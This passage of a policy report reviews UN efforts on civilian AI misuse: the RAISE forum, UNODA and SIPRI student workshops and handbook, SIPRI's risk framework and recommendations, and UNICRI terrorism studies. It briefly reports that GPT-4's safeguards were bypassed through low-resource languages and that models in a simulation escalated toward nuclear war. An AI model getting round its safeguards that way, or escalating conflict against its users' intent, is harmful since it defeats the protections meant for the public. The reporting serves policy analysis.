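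Informal talks have sometimes influenced governments. In 2024 the Chinese and American presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Afina and Mannsperger credit this partly to a long series of meetings between academics from the two countries. Tsinghua University, which led the Chinese side, also has a member in RAISE. The example supports the use of informal talks, but not necessarily the partnership with Microsoft, since the meetings were between researchers. It is also hard to know whether the presidents would have reached the same agreement without these meetings.

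A corporate partner brings money and technical knowledge. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also a member, said at the 2025 workshop that platforms such as RAISE have trouble finding funds, and UNIDIR has little unrestricted money for them. A company also knows what engineers can realistically do. Diplomats writing a rule alone might require an explanation for every answer a neural network gives, which developers usually cannot provide.

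The first objection to RAISE is that Microsoft has many roles in it. Microsoft co-founded RAISE, helps fund it, has two of the six company members, helped choose speakers for the first conference and is now helping to write guidelines for its own industry. There is no evidence that it has abused this position, but a supplier has an interest in guidelines it can meet cheaply, and in discussions that focus on responsible use rather than on whether it should sell a product at all.

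In *When algorithms go to war*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX makes a broader version of this objection. It warns that technology companies are close to political power and have growing influence over military operations, and it wants states to act soon. A forum where companies and officials get used to working together could make such action less likely. UNIDIR would reply that officials cannot regulate a technology they do not understand. Both can be true, so it matters who else attends the meetings and what the public can see of the results.

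Because RAISE's members are unlisted and its discussions unattributed, it is also harder to judge whether the group achieves anything. UNIDIR can list meetings, speakers and publications, but not a product that a company changed because of RAISE. There is little evidence in general of what developers do with UN research.

A small private group is well suited to sharing failures and finding out what companies could accept, but much less suited to writing standards, because those affect people outside the group. UNIDIR could keep the discussions confidential and still publish the names of all participating organisations, successive drafts of the framework, and the changes each company requests. Some companies might leave as a result, but UNIDIR would at least know which of them had wanted influence without being named.

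The link with Microsoft may also affect who joins, since Google or OpenAI might hesitate to discuss weaknesses in their models in a group co-founded by a competitor. Neither has given this as a reason. UNIDIR could test this by inviting them to a separate, government-funded meeting on chemical and biological misuse, chaired by its own weapons specialists.

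## How UNODA and SIPRI taught AI students and engineers about misuse

While UNIDIR was meeting company representatives, UNODA and SIPRI tried to reach engineers before most of them had joined a company. Between 2022 and 2025 they ran two-day workshops for graduate students, met professors, and wrote a handbook and slides that any lecturer can use. Probably about 100 students attended the workshops. UNODA has reported where many of them came from and what they did at the workshops, but not whether they now work differently.

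### A gap in engineers' education

The project was based on the claim that civilian AI researchers know too little about misuse and their own part in preventing it, but UNODA gives no survey figures for this. The fullest support comes from *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026), which the project's EU grant helped to fund. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, sat on the project's advisory board. He and Boulanin write that most technical universities have no dedicated classes on responsible research and do not make students aware of dual-use risks. Where ethics classes exist, they are often separate from the technical courses, and students may see them as unrelated to engineering.

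To support this claim, they cite two articles on ethics education rather than a count of courses. A remark by Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is consistent with this. She told a UN meeting in October 2024 that many researchers do not know that people in AI governance want to work with them, according to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), a log of the project's activities.

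The claim is plausible, though it comes from people who teach or promote the subject. It also combines two problems that need different remedies. People who don't know that a model can be dangerous can learn this in an afternoon, but those who know and have no say over whether it goes online need a supervisor or employer who will listen, which a student workshop cannot provide.

The first workshop took place a year after the release of ChatGPT, when newspapers were full of warnings about AI. By then, students had probably heard that people could misuse the technology, but fewer would have asked how somebody could misuse their own thesis project. The organisers built their course around that question.

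### Two dozen events

SIPRI counts seven thematic dialogues, two public panels, six closed-door roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students and four roundtables with faculty, or 24 events in all. More than 200 experts from universities, companies, governments and international organisations shared their views during the project. At the first dialogue, in September 2023, 15 of them spent two days discussing which trends in AI research might create risks and how to reduce those risks.

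A six-member advisory board advised the project but made no decisions. Five members were professors: Raja Chatila, Frank Dignum, Edson Prestes, Righetti and Julia Stoyanovich. The sixth, the late Abhishek Gupta, worked for the Boston Consulting Group and had founded an AI ethics institute in Montreal. The board also helped the project reach universities. Dignum's university, Umeå, helped with the first student workshop, and Righetti and Stoyanovich's university hosted the last.

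| Place | Dates | Partner | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö | 16–17 November 2023 | Malmö University, Umeå University | 24, from 17 countries |
| Tallinn | 14–15 February 2024 | Tallinn University of Technology | 18, from 13 countries |
| Lisbon | 6–7 June 2024 | Instituto Superior Técnico | 18, from 11 countries |
| Brussels | 20–21 November 2024 | VUB AI Experience Centre | No figure in UNODA's log |
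| New York | 8–9 May 2025 | New York University | No figure; researchers and teachers also attended |

UNODA had planned four workshops, so the New York meeting is presumably SIPRI's fifth. The three workshops with known attendance had 60 students in total. If the other two were about as large, the five had roughly 100 students.

The organisers paid for travel and accommodation, which helps explain the range of countries. Students from China and India attended each of the first three workshops. Iranians and Singaporeans attended the one in Tallinn, and Brazilians, Germans, South Koreans and a Syrian attended the one in Lisbon. Young engineers from such different countries rarely get to discuss the misuse of AI together, and some of them may one day advise their governments.

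Applicants for the two-day event in Brussels had to be master's or doctoral students in AI, robotics or a related field. They needed no knowledge of ethics or security and had no homework, and those who finished received a UN certificate. UNODA and SIPRI selected participants for their motivation and for diversity of country, gender, discipline and career plans. This was a sensible way to assemble a lively group, but people who volunteer for an event on peace and security have probably already thought about the subject.

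The call for Brussels was open to universities in Europe, Africa, Asia, Oceania, the Middle East, and Central and South America. It excluded the United States and Canada, whose universities train many of the people who go on to work for the largest AI developers. The New York meeting partly made up for this. Its first day covered how to teach dual-use risks in technical degrees, and on the second, participants met UN officials and the chair of the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

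The project also produced podcasts and articles by guest authors for people who could not attend. One article, *The CELL approach* by Titus and Conn, is directly relevant to teaching the subject. Drawing on a working group on AI in defence systems, Titus and Conn observe that practitioners and policymakers take a risk when they ask a hard question or admit that they do not understand something. Students who might have to criticise their own supervisor's research face the same risk, and a workshop away from their university makes it easier for them to speak.

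### Two days in Lisbon

The Lisbon workshop had eight women and ten men. The day before it began, the organisers held a roundtable at the same university for AI experts and people who design AI courses. Participants discussed, under the Chatham House Rule, how to fit peace and security into the training of future practitioners.

Over the next two days the students discussed how someone might misuse civilian AI, which international rules apply, and how a researcher can reduce the danger. They also wrote their own risk assessments and did a "red and blue teaming" exercise, in which a red team looks for ways to attack or misuse a system and a blue team tries to stop them. The method comes from military and computer security training.

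UNODA gives no timetable for the two days and reproduces none of the students' assessments. But the model slides it produced with SIPRI, *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* (2025), cover the same three subjects in three sessions, so they give a fair idea of how such a course runs.

The first session is about recognising a risk. Students learn to distinguish intended use from misuse, and malfunctions from harm caused by a system that works properly. Then they form groups of four or five and spend 15 minutes looking for ways AI could undermine peace and security. Each group briefly presents its examples before an open discussion. The instructor asks students to think beyond states and armies, because the slides define peace and security to include people's needs and rights.

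The students then learn to define risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, or more fully as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. They sort examples into accidental, misuse and structural risks, and trace how far the harm might spread beyond its first victims. At the end of the session, they discuss whether anyone could misuse their own research, what would make that easy or hard, and whether the danger comes from how they built a system or from how they plan to release it.

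That last distinction is the most useful idea in the course, because a student may have little influence over what a laboratory researches but can often decide whether to put the code online, and in what form.

The second session covers governance and begins with the question of whether AI is a "Wild West". The instructor sorts existing rules into binding law, non-binding guidance and self-regulation, and explains why governments struggle to agree. This part of the course goes out of date fastest, and the slides still list the American executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

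In the third session, students assess risks in three steps. They work out what could go wrong, judge whether the risk is tolerable, and decide what they can do themselves and what they should pass on to others. They can accept the risk, reduce it, avoid it by stopping the work, or transfer it by alerting colleagues or, higher up, an institution or government. According to the slides, students will seldom be able to accept a risk to peace and security.

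### The method applied to a goat counter

Suppose a student has written software that lets a small drone follow and count a herd of goats, so that farmers lose fewer animals. She wants to put the code, the trained model and a manual online for anyone to use.

Her group first maps the risks. The drone might fly too low and frighten the herd onto a road, which is an accidental risk. Someone might retrain the model to follow people leaving a demonstration, which is misuse. There is also a structural risk that people may have to get used to being watched from the air if such software becomes cheap and common.

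The students then estimate how likely and how serious the misuse is. Righetti and Boulanin explain that a mature software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper, that a public repository reaches more people than a journal that charges for access, and that poor documentation makes reuse harder even for experts. The student's package is finished, free and well documented, so the red team rates the likelihood of misuse as high, or 3 on a scale of 1 to 3. The harm to the people followed would be serious but limited, so the red team rates it 2. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score of 6 out of a possible 9.

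The blue team suggests splitting the release. Anyone could download the part that counts goats in a photograph. The part that steers a drone after a moving target would go only to researchers and farm cooperatives that identify themselves and agree not to track people. The group now puts the likelihood at 1, and the score falls to 2. The student should also tell her supervisor, who may know of similar projects with the same problem.

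The drawback of the change is that a farmer with no cooperative nearby loses a free tool. Righetti and Boulanin want researchers to weigh such benefits against the risks and to consult people with other interests, because such judgements are partly subjective. Another group might easily have scored the goat counter differently. By arguing about the scores, the student learned that she had more choices than publishing everything or nothing, and that lesson matters more than the scores themselves.

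The scoring works less well for biological weapons. Suppose the project is a model that designs proteins, and the group thinks catastrophic misuse is very unlikely. The score is 1 times 3, or 3. The sample grid that Righetti and Boulanin print labels a score of 3 as medium, but the key beneath the grid classes scores from 1 to 3 as low risk, which "may require no action". The key also places a score of 6 in both the medium and the high band.

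These are probably slips, but the first affects rare events with terrible consequences, which matter most for weapons of mass destruction. A three-point scale would also give a release that might kill a hundred people the same severity score as one that might kill a million. Righetti and Boulanin do say elsewhere that the possibility of massive misuse and severe harm may justify pausing the work or not publishing it. An instructor could turn this into a rule that any project with a conceivable path to mass casualties goes to an outside specialist before release, whatever its score.

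### Lessons from biology

In May 2024 UNODA reported on a public discussion of what the AI community can learn from the biotechnology industry. Eleonore Pauwels, Rik Bleijs and Clarissa Rios spoke about how the two fields are converging, what risks this creates and how to reduce them. Righetti and Boulanin later described several of biology's safeguards and considered whether engineers could copy them.

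Two websites that host draft papers in biology and medicine screen them before posting for material that could threaten health or biosecurity. Roboticists have no equivalent, and Righetti and Boulanin suggest creating one. Companies that make synthetic DNA commonly ask customers to identify themselves and state what the order is for, and the owner of a risky code repository could do the same. Laboratories are ranked by biosafety level, with stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. AI companies have already adapted this idea for their models, and Righetti and Boulanin would like roboticists to rank their research in a similar way.

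Researchers can also publish a finding without the details that would help an attacker. Righetti and Boulanin give the example of the 2022 drug-design experiment, whose list of toxic molecules stayed secret.

Some of these safeguards work less well when engineers adopt them. A DNA company can refuse to ship a suspicious order. Someone who controls access to a model can refuse a download, but the first dishonest user who gets the files can copy them and pass them on. Biologists also have to follow rules on who may do certain research and where. AI students face few such controls, so their habits depend far more on what they happen to learn.

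The text of the teaching slides gives deepfakes and disinformation as examples and does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though students could bring them up in the group discussion. This is slightly odd, because the EU funded the project, and Marketa Homolkova, an EU disarmament official, singled out the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons when she opened the project's event at the United Nations in October 2024.

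The organisers may have wanted material that suited every student. A student of computer vision or robotics can easily see how someone might misuse a drone, but may never work with proteins. Righetti and Boulanin also argue that only a few well-resourced actors, such as states, can produce biological weapons, while any motivated person can build an armed drone from open designs and shop-bought parts. This is a good reason to teach roboticists about drones first, but a weaker one for students who plan to build general-purpose models or biological tools, because it is not yet known whether AI will increase the number of actors who can produce biological weapons. Those students would benefit from a separate session led by a biosecurity specialist.

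### The Handbook

The course's main written product is the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025), which UNODA published on 31 July 2025. The handbook is for educators who want to add material to their courses and for individual readers. It is meant to give practitioners the basic knowledge and means to understand, evaluate and reduce the risk of misuse.

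The chapters follow a similar order to the slides. UNODA's *The governance of AI and international peace and security* (2025) covers the rules in 18 pages, and the next chapter, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), is a 21-page how-to guide. As in the workshops, decisions about how to develop and release a technology are central.

A lecturer could assign a guide of that length for a single class, which is an advantage over the long reports that most UN bodies produce. Lecturers would still have to find room for it in a degree already full of mathematics and programming. UNODA's catalogue lists the Handbook only in English, so students in some of the countries the project recruited from would need a translation. SIPRI found the same limitation in civil society groups' material on responsible AI.

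UNODA and SIPRI began promoting their approach before the official publication date. On 10 July 2025, Ovink and Palayer spoke at the AI for Good summit in Geneva with Vivianne Manlai of the Talos Network. They told an audience of more than 200 that change has to start with educating practitioners.

### Did the students learn anything?

UNODA's accounts of the workshops are positive in tone and list attendance, countries and activities. They include no before-and-after survey, no follow-up with former students, and no example of a project that someone changed as a result. Students received a UN certificate for completing the workshop, but it is not evidence of what they could do afterwards. UNODA also does not name any university that has made the material part of a degree.

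Even so, students who spend two days examining how their own research could be misused will probably notice risks they had overlooked, and teachers have long used group exercises like this for that purpose. It is much less certain that students will keep the habit in a first job with deadlines.

The organisers could have learned more about the workshop's effects with little extra work. Before the workshop, each student could have read a description of an invented project, listed its risks and proposed safeguards. Afterwards, they could have done the same for a second project, and markers who did not know which answer came first could have compared the two. If there were more good candidates than places, the organisers could have chosen among them by lottery and used those not selected as a comparison group. A year later, they could have asked both groups whether they had assessed the risks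 of anything before releasing it.

At this scale, with about 100 people in each group, even a careful study could have reliably detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who carry out a risk assessment (calculated using the usual statistical standards). It might have missed a smaller but still worthwhile improvement.

A hundred students are too few to change the habits of a profession, since a single large university may enrol more computing students than that in one year. They would have more influence if several went on to run laboratories or to work at small companies where nobody else would think about misuse. Doctoral students are a good choice because some will soon be supervising others.

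### Teaching the teachers

UNODA and SIPRI also work with people who will teach many students themselves, which is their answer to the objection about scale. They held the four faculty roundtables for this purpose and designed the Handbook for use in existing courses. In a two-hour session in Brussels, participants discussed how students planning AI careers could get formal training in responsible innovation as part of their degree, according to *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners*, a page from the local AI institute FARI.

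Righetti and Boulanin agree that current teachers need training first, since most of them never studied the subject either. They propose workshops at universities and robotics conferences, and recommend the UNODA and SIPRI material as a free resource. They want teachers to cover dual-use risk within core technical courses, for example while a class is designing a robot for a particular task. They think individuals and universities could do this fairly easily, without national or international coordination.

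Lecturers who use the material could reach more students than the workshops did. If 20 lecturers each taught it to a class of 50, they would reach 1,000 students a year, ten times as many as the five workshops together. These figures are hypothetical, because nobody outside the project can tell how many lecturers have used the slides. UNODA could get a rough idea by asking the professors who came to its roundtables whether they have changed a course.

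Lecturers also need a reason to include the subject in their courses. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that funding agencies require a risk assessment before they pay for a project, and that journals and conferences treat a serious assessment as a scientific contribution. They consider awards the easiest step because they need little agreement among institutions. A funder's requirement would probably achieve the most, because it would reach researchers who would never apply for a workshop on peace, and professors would have to teach their students how to meet it.

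The project's events have ended, but in June 2026 UNODA's resource page, *Responsible AI and peace and security*, still offered the Handbook and the educational material. It listed no new grant or further student workshops. The slides still include the outdated American order, and keeping the material current would cost some money, as would another round of training for teachers. UNODA has continued to speak to young researchers elsewhere, including at Princeton.

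## What the UNODA and SIPRI project found and recommended

The project's workshops and company meetings also provided material for a report that SIPRI published in November 2025. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink wrote it mainly for people who help make international rules on AI, including diplomats in the First Committee. They conclude that developers could prevent or reduce most dangers of civilian AI through responsible innovation. But they expect competition to stop many developers from doing enough unless governments set minimum standards.

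### Four dimensions of risk

SIPRI describes a risk along four dimensions:

- causal pathway: how AI leads to harm, whether through misuse, by accident or through wider changes in society
- characteristics of the AI: mainly whether it is a general-purpose or a specialised model, which can affect what someone would need to repurpose it
- domain of impact: politics, computer networks or the physical world
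- state of knowledge: whether the risk is known or speculative

The three authors give most space to the causal pathway. Misuse means deliberately using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to steal personal data and extort money, letting the model choose which data to take and how much ransom to demand.

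Accidental risks arise without bad intent, when a system fails or when it works as designed and still does harm. For example, social media algorithms that choose posts to suit each user can cut people off from other opinions. Structural risks come from the progress of AI as a whole, which could put many people out of work, lead people to rely on software for their judgements, or cause conflict over minerals and water. The decision whether to publish the most advanced models could also be destabilising. SIPRI considers it plausible that open release could help armed groups as well as armies, and that secrecy could make excluded states feel inferior and lead them to seek new weapons.

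To illustrate the scheme, suppose a small company sells access to a model that designs new pesticides, and a customer using a false name has it search for poisons. The pathway is misuse, the model is specialised, and the harm would be physical. The state of knowledge is mixed, because the drug-design experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that a model can produce a list of candidates, but nobody has shown that a customer could turn such a list into a weapon.

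These labels help the company choose a response. It can check who its customers are, because the risk comes from a customer's intentions. It can also restrict access without affecting the general public, who have no use for such a specialised model. Neither measure would work if the company had put the model online for anyone to download.

The same model could also cause harm even if every customer were honest. It could cause an accident if it wrongly predicted that a compound was harmless and a factory then produced it. There would also be a structural risk if dozens of countries acquired such models and began to suspect one another's chemical industries.

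The scheme does not cover makers who intend harm. A government laboratory that trained a model to find poisons would not be misusing it under SIPRI's definition, although the CWC would forbid the work. Blum's front companies are harder to classify, because the owner wants a weapon and the staff do not know it. The four dimensions leave out likelihood and severity, so a company or ministry cannot use them to decide which risk to deal with first.

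### How likely and how serious

SIPRI treats it as beyond dispute that people can misuse AI to cause harm. Experts disagree about how much harm misuse will do, and about the likelihood and severity of accidental and structural harm. SIPRI does not estimate the chance that AI will help someone carry out a chemical, biological or nuclear attack, or how many people such an attack might kill. Its examples of actual misuse are a faked recording, cybercrime and modified drones. These show that misuse happens, but they are weak evidence about biological weapons, which are much harder to make than a fake recording.

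The project also asked experts from government, universities, companies and civil society to rate their concern about three uses of AI from 0 to 5. It then asked them whether recent generative AI, which produces new text, images or designs, was "game-changing" because it introduced new threats. The averages below are calculated from the votes that SIPRI published.

| Use of AI | Average concern | Experts who called generative AI game-changing |
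|---|---|---|
| Political purposes, such as surveillance and deception | 4.9 (15 answers) | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 4.4 (15 answers) | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 3.7 (14 answers) | 3 of 11 |

The experts were least worried about physical attacks and disagreed most about what AI had changed in that area. But a "physical attack" could be anything from an armed drone to a nerve agent, and the survey had no separate question about weapons of mass destruction. A single score for concern also combines likelihood with severity, so an expert who thought a biological attack very unlikely but potentially catastrophic might give it a 2 or a 5. The survey is a poor guide to expert opinion in general because each of these questions got at most 15 answers, from people the organisers had invited.

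SIPRI argues that governments need not wait for experts to agree, because responsible innovation can reduce every type of risk. This is true of simple precautions such as customer checks, which will deter some criminals whether or not the company has the right view of biological weapons. The argument is weaker for budgets, because a testing institute that can afford only one more specialist has to choose between a virologist and an expert on elections.

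The briefs by Reinhold and colleagues are more useful on this point because they have separate sections on chemical, biological and nuclear risk, each by a different specialist. In the chemical section, Blum describes a 2018 German case that supports his view that the later, practical stages are the hardest. A supporter of Islamic State with no laboratory experience made small amounts of ricin, a plant toxin, with instructions from contacts in Tunisia. Blum writes that an AI system could in principle have given the man similar instructions. But his plan for spreading the toxin might well have destroyed much of it, and the authorities arrested him before he could try.

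Filippa Lentzos, who wrote the section on biology, divides the debate into a stage of raising awareness, a stage of hyperbole and a more recent "reality check". She begins the hyperbole stage with a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which undergraduates asked chatbots about dangerous viruses. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four that might cause a pandemic and suggested where someone without the necessary skills could get help. The exercise attracted much political attention, although the students had only collected information.

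Lentzos thinks people wrongly apply what they know about nuclear weapons to biological ones. The main obstacle to a nuclear weapon comes at the start, because a state needs large plants to produce the fissile material. The rest is comparatively straightforward. Pathogens are easier to obtain than fissile material, which makes biological weapons look cheap and simple. But living organisms are fragile and keep changing, so learning to handle them and produce them in quantity for a weapon takes a long period of trial and error. Lentzos concludes that it is not at all clear how much AI will change the threat.

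Lentzos's argument is a good answer to anyone who treats a list of viruses as a weapon, but it doesn't show that AI is useless during trial and error, when people most need an experienced adviser. A model that could reliably explain why an experiment had failed would lower the barrier she considers most important. Her evidence ends in 2024, so it can't show what newer models can do. A better test would give beginners a harmless laboratory task, let half of them use a current model, and compare the results.

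Saltini's nuclear section covers command systems, not how someone might build a bomb, so the risks she describes are mostly accidental and structural. One weakness she identifies in current AI is that a model may pursue a goal in ways its users did not want. In one simulation, five models tended to escalate a conflict, and one model's stated reason for a step towards nuclear war was "I just want to have peace in the world". The researchers tested the models without further training, and Saltini notes that developers could probably correct this behaviour. They would find it harder to predict what a model would do in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

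Her proposed threshold is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. Whether a system meets it depends on the model, its role, and how much human control and backup there is. A program that looks for missiles in satellite images might be acceptable as one of several independent checks but would be dangerous if officers had nothing else to rely on. The threshold is more practical than a general promise to keep humans in control, because engineers can trace what would happen if the program were wrong.

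### What companies and universities do

SIPRI drew its findings on current practice from published sources and the project's meetings, and it calls some of the evidence anecdotal. According to SIPRI, the largest companies routinely test their models for dangerous knowledge and take steps to prevent misuse, but their commitment can change quickly. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google and Anthropic reportedly rushed to release similar models. In 2025, around the time the US government turned against AI regulation, Meta and YouTube said they would loosen some of their restrictions. But the news reports SIPRI cites for this are mostly about posts and videos, so they are weak evidence that companies relaxed their safeguards against weapons.

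Companies also differ in how open they are. They publish general accounts of their safety work but few technical details, for example on how they test whether a model could help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. At a closed meeting, several company representatives told SIPRI that such details could help attackers get past the safeguards. They preferred to share the details only with other companies and government agencies. This is a good reason to keep test questions secret, but not to conceal who ran a test, what result the company had decided was acceptable, or whether a bad result delayed a release.

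Smaller companies told SIPRI that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they had little or no money to address them. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and basic ways to screen customers. Their answers support Blum's concern about young companies, which may sell the specialised models that matter most in chemistry and biology. SIPRI does not say how many small companies it consulted. Those that agree to discuss responsible AI are probably more interested in the subject than most, so small companies in general may give dual-use concerns even less priority.

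Large universities often have a board that can assess whether someone could misuse a piece of research. Researchers usually have to approach the board themselves, and many, especially junior ones, publish without doing so. Science and engineering degrees rarely teach students how to judge the risk, and careful work on misuse does not help researchers get promoted. SIPRI names New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn as exceptions that have made some effort to teach this. Three of the four helped with the project's student workshops, so there may well be others that SIPRI had less reason to notice.

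Civil society groups publish free guidance on responsible AI, but mostly in English, and they seldom connect responsible AI with peace and security except when discussing weapons risks. Some safeguards have worked less well in other languages. Researchers got past the safety features of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by writing to it in languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, for which it had little training data. A company that tests its model only in English could overestimate how well the model refuses dangerous requests.

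### Why companies may test too little

SIPRI's main argument against relying on self-governance is that managing AI risk is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each can gain by leaving the effort to others. All AI companies benefit if the public can trust their products, yet the company that launches first may win the most customers. Researchers at OpenAI had warned some years earlier that the pressure to launch first could lead companies to spend too little on safety.

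In an example with invented numbers, two companies compete for a $100 million market. If they launch at the same time, each earns $50 million. Careful testing costs $10 million and delays the launch, so if only one company tests, the other launches first and earns $80 million, leaving its rival $20 million. Each untested launch also costs both companies an average of $15 million, because an incident with one model makes customers wary of all of them.

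| Profit in millions of dollars | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 40, B 40 | A −5, B 65 |
| A skips testing | A 65, B −5 | A 20, B 20 |

If B tests, A earns 65 by skipping and 40 by testing. If B skips, A earns 20 by skipping and loses 5 by testing. So A does better by skipping whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both skip and earn 20 each, although they would have earned 40 each if both had tested. Neither could rely on the other's promise to test, because either company could gain 25 by breaking it.

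A regulator could change this with a fine of more than $25 million for skipping the tests, provided it caught every offender. If it caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed $50 million. The companies would then earn more than they did without the rule, so some might welcome it.

The table leaves out the public, who would suffer most from a chemical or biological attack. Even a company with no competitors might test too little, because it would bear only a small part of that harm. Governments therefore have another reason to act besides the collective action problem.

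A defender of self-governance could object that real companies play this game repeatedly. Few companies train frontier models, and they release new ones often, so they can watch each other and stop cooperating with a rival that cuts corners. Customers may also avoid a company they consider careless. In the example, testing becomes the better choice for both companies once the expected earnings of the first to launch fall from $80 million to below $55 million. Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop shared safety practices, and many leading companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks.

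Companies and customers can punish carelessness only if they can see it, and few outsiders know how thoroughly a company tested its model for biological knowledge. Most customers also have little reason to care, because a model that would help an attacker may still serve them well. A newcomer that has made no promises can also take the market from companies that keep theirs. Self-governance has produced real safety work, but it gives no assurance that this work will continue when a company is under pressure. This justifies independent checks, though not necessarily detailed rules on how to build a model.

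Governments face a similar problem, since a state that regulates strictly may fear that a rival will get ahead. SIPRI also sees less interest in the United States in international coordination on AI safety. A government with a large market can still make a difference by regulating alone, because every company that wants to sell there has to follow its rules. The EU has tried this with its AI Act, but it left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the law. It did so after heavy lobbying by companies and, reportedly, also because methods for testing models were still immature.

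In his section for Reinhold and colleagues, Blum advised the EU to prepare further rules on AI and chemical weapons but to wait before adopting them, because the risks were still unclear and a bad law would be hard to correct. He also suspected that some companies supported early regulation because they expected it to be weak. Waiting is good advice for technical requirements, which can quickly become outdated. It is less convincing as a reason not to require companies to test their models and report the results to a regulator, since those results would help clarify the risks.

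### The recommendations

SIPRI makes 15 recommendations but does not estimate their cost, set deadlines or explain how to measure progress. The table summarises the main recommendations. Its costs and evidence of success are estimates that do not come from SIPRI.

| Who would act | What SIPRI recommends | Likely cost | Evidence that it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors and lecturers | Discuss misuse in technical classes and bring in other disciplines | A few teaching hours, plus training | The subject appears in course descriptions and exams |
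| Journals, prize committees and heads of department | Reward researchers who assess the risks of their work | Mostly staff time | Published criteria for acceptance, prizes or promotion include it |
| Large AI companies | Publish more about how they assess risk | Low in money, some loss of secrecy | Reports name the testers and explain what the company did with the results |
| Large AI companies | Let approved outsiders test models without safety restrictions | Moderate: secure access, staff and legal work | Outsiders publish findings that the company could not veto |
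| Small AI companies | Use free checklists or outside help | Days of staff time for each product | A customer or funder can ask to see the assessment |
| Industry organisations | Share good methods and adapt them for small companies | Low to moderate | Small companies report that they use the material |
| Governments | Encourage universities to teach responsible innovation | Moderate: grants and training | The share of AI degrees that include it rises |
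| Governments | Build independent testing capacity and advise small companies | High: specialists, computing power and security | A public body tests models and reports regularly |
| International organisations | Inform states, coordinate their own work and help countries pool testing resources | Low for meetings, higher for shared testing | States without their own institute can obtain test results |

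The proposal for outside testing is the most valuable one for chemical and biological risk. Testers who can use a model only with its safety restrictions can learn how well it refuses dangerous questions, but they need access without those restrictions to find out what an attacker might get if the safeguards failed. SIPRI reports that companies' terms of service often discourage or effectively prevent independent researchers from trying to break a model's safeguards. Companies could change those terms quickly, but they would also have to choose testers they can trust with the results.

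The recommendations to universities are cheaper to carry out and easier to check, since an outsider can see whether a course description includes the subject. Its inclusion does not prove that graduates will behave differently, but a university could at least test whether students had learned the method by asking them to assess a risk in an exam.

Government testing would probably cost the most, and many countries could not afford it alone. SIPRI suggests that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, could help them pool resources and expertise. Pooling would be harder when testing for weapons risks than for ordinary software faults, because some specialists need a security clearance and others who have one may not be allowed to use what they know. A shared testing service might therefore have to withhold the test questions from most governments and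 tell them only whether a model had passed.

SIPRI's recommendations to UN bodies would take few resources to carry out but depend on other organisations. SIPRI recommends that UNODA and other UN bodies use a joint working group to coordinate work on AI under the chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons treaties. UNODA could invite the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency but could not order them to take part. SIPRI also recommends that the UN's new scientific panel on AI keep peace and security permanently on its agenda. It would be easy to check whether the panel does this.

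Member states agreed to create that panel in 2025. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found that progress elsewhere was slower, with many of the year's discussions still about terminology and key concerns rather than concrete measures. Two of the three also wrote the project's report, so this assessment comes from people who had hoped for more progress.

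The recommendations by Reinhold and colleagues are narrower, and some would be easier to verify. Saltini wants the EU to consider setting up a task force on AI and nuclear risk. Blum suggests that the EU and its members work through the Australia Group, in which 42 states and the EU coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. They could propose that the group's control lists include AI software especially relevant to developing new chemical agents. The lists did not mention AI when Blum wrote, so anyone could check the next edition to see whether the proposal had succeeded.

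Blum also urges the EU to fund faster research. He warns that the results of a three-year project, followed by a year or two of implementation, would be out of date before anyone used them. The EU gave UNODA and SIPRI's project 36 months. That was reasonable for developing teaching material, but governments that want to know what current models can do will need results much sooner.

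## UNICRI and UN Counter-Terrorism Centre studies of terrorist use of AI

While UNODA and SIPRI tried to teach engineers to foresee misuse, UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT) wrote mainly for the police and officials who have to respond to it. Their main study, *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), describes 16 ways terrorists might use AI. The two bodies had found no clear evidence that any terrorist group was using AI directly, so most of the list is a forecast. Only one item, a disease designed to harm a particular ethnic group, concerns weapons of mass destruction.

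### An earlier study of criminals

The forecast grew out of *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of ordinary crime published in November 2020 by UNICRI, the EU police agency Europol and the cybersecurity company Trend Micro. The three partners held a workshop in March 2020 with police cybercrime specialists, the International Criminal Court and advisers to Europol's cybercrime centre.

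The report distinguishes between using AI and abusing it. A criminal who uses an AI program to guess passwords is using AI, while one who hacks someone's smart speaker is abusing it. The report also separates present threats from future ones, for which there was no evidence yet. Its definition of "present" is broad and includes laboratory demonstrations and criminals' online discussions as well as actual crimes.

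The partners also looked for AI in real malicious software. They wrote rules for recognising popular machine-learning programs and ran those rules on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. To avoid false alarms, they counted a file as malicious only if at least two antivirus programs had flagged it. This was a more direct test than asking experts, but it would miss malicious software that was written using AI but contained no AI program.

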